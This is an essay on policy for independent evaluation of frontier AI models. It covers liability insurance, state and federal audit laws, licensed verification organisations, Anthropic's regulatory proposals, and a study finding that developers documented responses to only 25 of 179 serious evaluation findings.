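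AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the leading proposals for licensed evaluators because developers would typically still select and pay them. The essay proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance instead. To set a premium, the insurer would have to estimate how likely the developer was to cause harm. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own capital when claims arrived, whereas an auditor that misses a danger may lose some reputation but doesn't normally have to pay for the damage.

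A developer could still threaten to change insurers, but this should be less effective than threatening to change auditors, because a rival insurer that offered a lower premium after a superficial assessment would be taking on the risk itself. Insurers also have a reason to support safety measures that help everyone. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, and although its owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, a company that insures most of the neighbourhood does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for better safety research and share it among them.

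The argument is attractive for harms that are common enough to price, such as faulty software or bad financial advice. Even for these harms, insurers are finding AI difficult to insure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how they manage those models, or whether the safety controls they describe exist. Without this information, an insurer can't charge careless customers more than careful ones.

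Insurance can't replace evaluation, because the insurer needs someone to evaluate the model. But it makes the insurer, rather than the developer, the evaluator's client. An insurer wants to know about a danger before it sets a price, whereas a developer may prefer a report that omits it. The market for AI insurance may take a long time to develop, however. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security.

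Catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital covers a developer whose model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A thorough evaluation programme would cost $20 million a year and halve that chance. It would reduce the expected damage by $50 million a year, more than twice its cost. But the insurer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so its own expected losses would fall by only $2.5 million a year. It would have little financial reason to pay for the programme. It might also collect premiums for decades before anyone found out that it had set them too low.

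One possible solution is for the government to act as the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes an "AI Disaster Insurance Program" that would be compulsory for developers of models trained with above a set amount of computing power. The government would promise to cover very large losses and would charge each developer according to its risk. Governments often pay for disasters anyway, and they can cover far more than a private company. A developer could not switch to another insurer, but it could lobby for a lower price, and officials would need independent evaluations to defend a high one. Trout accepts that the financial argument fails for risks to human existence, because no government could pay for those either.

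AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up money in advance, a separate legal entity would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors regular interest. If a defined disaster happened, the money would cover losses. Regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a licence. Because the money is already set aside, investors can't escape the loss by going bankrupt, as an insurer might. But the cover would be limited to what they had put in, and someone would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely enough for a contract. Investors would also want to know how likely a catastrophe was before buying the bonds, so they too would need evaluations from someone the developer did not control.

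## What the law requires and what happens to the findings

Even an evaluator that a developer cannot choose or dismiss has no power to make the developer fix anything. That usually takes a law. American lawmakers have so far focused more on who evaluates AI models than on what a company must do about a bad result.

California's approach has changed quickly. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits, according to Lawfare. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, large developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish a report before they release a model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any third-party evaluators. A company that used no third-party evaluators only has to say so.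 StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws about the evaluators themselves, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Another proposal, the Assure Act, would go further by putting auditors inside the companies, according to Washenko's December article, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

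The table compares the main laws and proposals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar and colleagues, surveys most of the American ones.

| Law or proposal | Must a company have an outside evaluation? | Who decides which evaluators qualify? | Publication, consequences and other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | No | Nobody | Developers publish their frameworks and risk summaries, and must follow their own frameworks |
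| California SB 813 (2026) | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | Evaluators report their methods each year; a court may take an audit into account |
| California AB 1405 (2026) | No | The same agency, which will keep a register | AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yes, every year from 2028 | No licensing body; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Rules for publishing audit results; penalties for breaking the Act |
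| Connecticut HB 5222 (2026) | No | The Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five | A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign it | No licensing body; evaluators must be qualified and independent | The AI Office can investigate and fine companies that break the AI Act |
| FRONTIER AI Act (US bill, July 2026) | Yes, every six months for very large developers | The Commerce Department | Evaluators would check whether companies were reducing catastrophic risks |
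| Great American AI Act (US draft, June 2026) | Yes, every six months for frontier models | CAISI | Evaluators would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct; some state AI laws would no longer apply |

### Trusting companies and checking their claims

New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to SB 53, so its strengths and weaknesses matter outside California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to implement the law. The report presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Governments may lock in ineffective policies if they regulate too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that government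 bodies can check the companies' claims.

California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs, and which incident reports deserve attention first. These decisions could determine how much anyone can verify. An official can ask for the records if a framework names the tests, the model versions and the thresholds, but has almost nothing to check if it promises only "appropriate testing".

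Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This worry is reasonable, because an official can easily spot a company that has published no framework but can't as easily spot one that has tested its model badly. The Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and treats SB 53 as a first step.

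SB 53 gives some test results legal force. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that developers covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promises extra safeguards above a certain score, the company must add them when a model exceeds that score. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can continue without pausing and still comply.

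The careers of the Carnegie report's contributors also show how small the field is. Since finishing work on the report, one has gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, two to Coefficient Giving and one to California's emergency services office. The report discloses all these moves.

### Licensing evaluators and requiring evaluation

A licence helps customers and officials recognise a competent evaluator, but it doesn't oblige anyone to hire one. SB 813 creates such a licence, called a designation, for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that check AI systems. According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The state must also have a procedure for suspending IVOs, taking into account problems such as misleading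 audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

No developer has to use an IVO. A company with strong safeguards might volunteer because a good report would reassure customers, but a company with weak safeguards has good reason not to. The state could therefore end up with careful evaluations of the companies that least need them.

The law is also unlikely to produce comparable results by itself. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to write one set of standards for meeting California's legal requirements and another for going well beyond them. The final law has no commission. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups, and applicants can propose their own methods. Two designated IVOs could therefore test the same model in quite different ways.

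IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This stops companies from paying for a favorable result, but IVOs may still hope to be hired again, which was also part of the problem in Gujarat. IVOs must report each year on their methods and on any relevant changes in their funding and governance, but the law doesn't require these reports to include their findings. The law sets a 2028 deadline for the agency's preparations, though Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a deadline for IVOs to obtain their designation. If the agency needs all that time, the first annual reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

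Lawsuits may give companies a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording covers only whether an audit took place, so a court would still need to read the findings to see whether the company passed. Connecticut's pilot offers more direct help to companies that pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if an easy audit helped a company win in court.

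Illinois requires evaluation but doesn't license the evaluators. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. A company with weak safeguards can't opt out, but it may be able to pick an undemanding auditor. It can also pass the audit by following a badly designed framework, which is also a weakness of audits under the White House Accord.

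The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that large developers must also regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits begin, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

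The two federal proposals would combine a licence with a requirement, which would deal with both reluctant companies and undemanding auditors. The public may want this too. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed down. They also cite a survey by Fathom in which 67% had a positive impression of IVOs. But Fathom was measuring support for its own idea, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* lists it as the source of that bill.

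### How a licensed evaluation would work

Kalkar and colleagues give the fullest account of what an IVO would do. Their version goes well beyond any of the American laws now in force:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need an independent evaluation, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. The same model might need one for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.
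2. An oversight body licenses IVOs and keeps checking that they deserve their licences.
3. Before testing, the IVO records its question, the version of the system, its methods and the evidence it needs.
4. The company provides access. If it objects to a request, it must suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
5. The IVO tests the system and reports its findings. For each serious fault, it states what evidence would show that the company had fixed it.
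6. The company corrects the fault or disputes the finding before a panel of other IVOs.
7. The IVO tests the system again, partly to check that the correction hasn't caused a new problem.
8. The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of what the IVO evaluated, the overall result and its limits.

Under the White House Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Under the arrangement discussed here, a government or an independent institution would also know about each fault and could see whether the company had corrected it.

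The public would learn much less. An outside researcher can't tell from a short statement whether the prompts were sensible or the testers tried hard enough. Kalkar and colleagues propose sharing combined results from many evaluations with standards bodies, which would help improve the tests, but readers of a single result would have to trust the IVO and its overseers. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain from a large new market for it.

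Speed may be a bigger practical problem. A finding would apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined, so a substantial update would need another review. If a company updated its model every two months and a disputed finding took four months to resolve, the panel would be ruling on a version that had already been replaced twice. The IVO could reduce the delay by retesting only the changes, but it would need to know what they were.

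The forum essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies by letting them proceed until an evaluator finds something wrong. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how to make it safe, and the essay argues that such deep uncertainty calls for caution instead.

Whether this objection applies to IVOs depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that companies can't benefit from withholding information. The burden stays with the evaluator if a company can still release its model after that result, but moves to the company if it has to provide the missing evidence first. A law that created IVOs would need to specify which rule applies.

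### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic has proposed a draft bill to Congress that specifies what would follow a bad result. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The potential harm would have to include at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

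The word "imminent" could exclude many serious findings. Suppose an evaluator shows that a model makes a novice five times as likely to produce a dangerous virus. Officials could struggle to call the risk imminent if nobody is planning to use the model that way yet, even though extra safeguards would be most useful at that point. Kalkar and colleagues also object that governments focusing on catastrophes would let developers set the agenda and neglect more common harms.

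Dario Amodei proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, though he opposes a general pause in AI development. Frontier laboratories would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A bad evaluation could therefore stop a model's development before it was finished.

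David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic already has METR staff working inside the company, so a requirement to admit evaluators would change less for Anthropic than for a rival without them. A new company approaching the frontier would also have to pay for assessments that earlier companies avoided while they were growing.

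But the government's power to block training would apply to Anthropic too, and could be very expensive for it. A company's support for a rule isn't enough to show that the rule is bad, and the details of a bill would be better evidence. The charge would be much stronger if companies could choose their own evaluators and thresholds, or if the rules covered small companies whose models posed little risk.

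### What companies did about 179 serious findings

Most of these laws are too new to judge by their effects, but outsiders have been publishing evaluations of frontier models for years. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Casper, Singh and colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies and governments had acted on them. The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings as follows:

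| Group | Findings | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Any distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | An empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | Findings that met criteria the researchers had set beforehand |
| Documented company response | 25 | A specific and proportionate measure that the company had described publicly and explicitly attributed |
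| No such response | 154 | At least one of those conditions was missing |

The 154 findings without a documented response make up 86% of the significant risks. A qualifying response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on who could use it, but not a general promise to take safety seriously. The researchers identified hazards using the companies' own frameworks, which is a strength because a company can't easily dismiss a danger it has already promised to manage.

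The 86% figure may include cases where companies fixed the problem. Suppose a university team finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin. The company blocks the prompt in its next version, and the system card mentions "improved biological safeguards" without crediting the team. Casper and colleagues would count this as a missing response, even though the company fixed the problem. A company might also have found the fault independently, or might not disclose a fix to avoid helping attackers.

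The 25 documented cases are therefore a minimum. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth. It also can't cover problems that evaluators reported only in private, which companies may be more willing to fix because the evaluator can explain them to staff directly. But some of the 25 documented responses may not have solved the problem.

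An undocumented fix is still a serious problem for a regulator, because nobody outside the company can check whether the fix works or whether the next model has the same fault.

Governments didn't respond much more often. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and that only one case led to binding action. Here too, some influence may be hidden, because officials can learn from a report without citing it. But binding action usually leaves a public record, so hidden influence is a less convincing explanation for why there was only one such case. Governments may instead have had few suitable powers. The EU could not use its main ones until August 2026, the last month the study covered.

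### How other industries get from a finding to a remedy

Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies would respond more consistently if AI had similar formal arrangements for access, response, correction, verification and follow-up.

Evaluators need access first, because they can't report on what they haven't seen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at operating nuclear power plants, while American AI companies mostly let evaluators in by agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns about exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw from publication. These clauses may persuade hesitant companies to take part, but a company could use one to suppress bad findings, and the public would be told only that a review had taken place.

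A law can require a company to respond to an evaluator's findings without giving the evaluator power over the company. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The same rule would suit AI evaluators well, since they often find problems that reasonable people assess differently. A developer could reject a finding but would have to explain why.

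Someone then has to check that the correction works. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a company a warning letter, it normally closes the case only after verifying the corrections, often through another inspection. An AI evaluator should retest with new prompts as well as the ones in its report, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse those particular prompts. The evaluator should also check that the model can still do its ordinary tasks.

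Follow-up keeps promised corrections from being forgotten. The transport board tracks its recommendations until it closes them, and can record a response as unacceptable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends that developers publish who is responsible for each action, when it should be finished, and how far it has progressed.

A company may still refuse to act, so some regulators can force a remedy. The FDA, for example, can order a recall of dangerous food if the company won't recall it voluntarily. An AI model that runs on its developer's own computers would be easier to recall than food, because the developer can switch it off. But nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any remedy has to come before release.

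These comparisons have limits. A food inspector can measure bacteria with a well-established test, whereas an AI evaluator may be estimating how a model would behave in a situation that has never occurred. A strict duty to correct every finding would therefore force companies to act on some findings that are wrong. This is a good reason to let companies dispute findings before a neutral body, but a much weaker reason to let them ignore findings without explanation.

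### Whether more public tests would help

All the findings in the Belfer study came from published reports, so secrecy can't explain why most had no documented response. Publishing more reports of the same kind would probably only add more unanswered findings and give Leicht more reason to worry that people will get used to doing nothing.

Standardised public tests might work better than the present mixture of reports. A company can dismiss a single university's finding by disputing the set-up, but that would be harder if every large developer's model had been given the same test and its own had done worst. Customers and insurers could also use the comparison without waiting for a regulator. The Belfer study can't show whether standardised tests would work better, because it doesn't compare similar findings from standardised and non-standardised tests.

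Bank supervision shows that findings can lead to corrections without being published. American bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, yet they can require a bank to correct serious problems and then check that it has done so. But the public has to trust the examiners, who may be too lenient or too slow. Publication is therefore useful partly as a check on the regulator.

One inexpensive reform would be to require developers to answer each serious finding publicly within a fixed time, stating whether they accept it, what they have changed and whether the evaluator has retested the model. They could withhold details that would help an attacker. Researchers could then count how many problems developers had fixed, instead of searching system cards for an acknowledgement.
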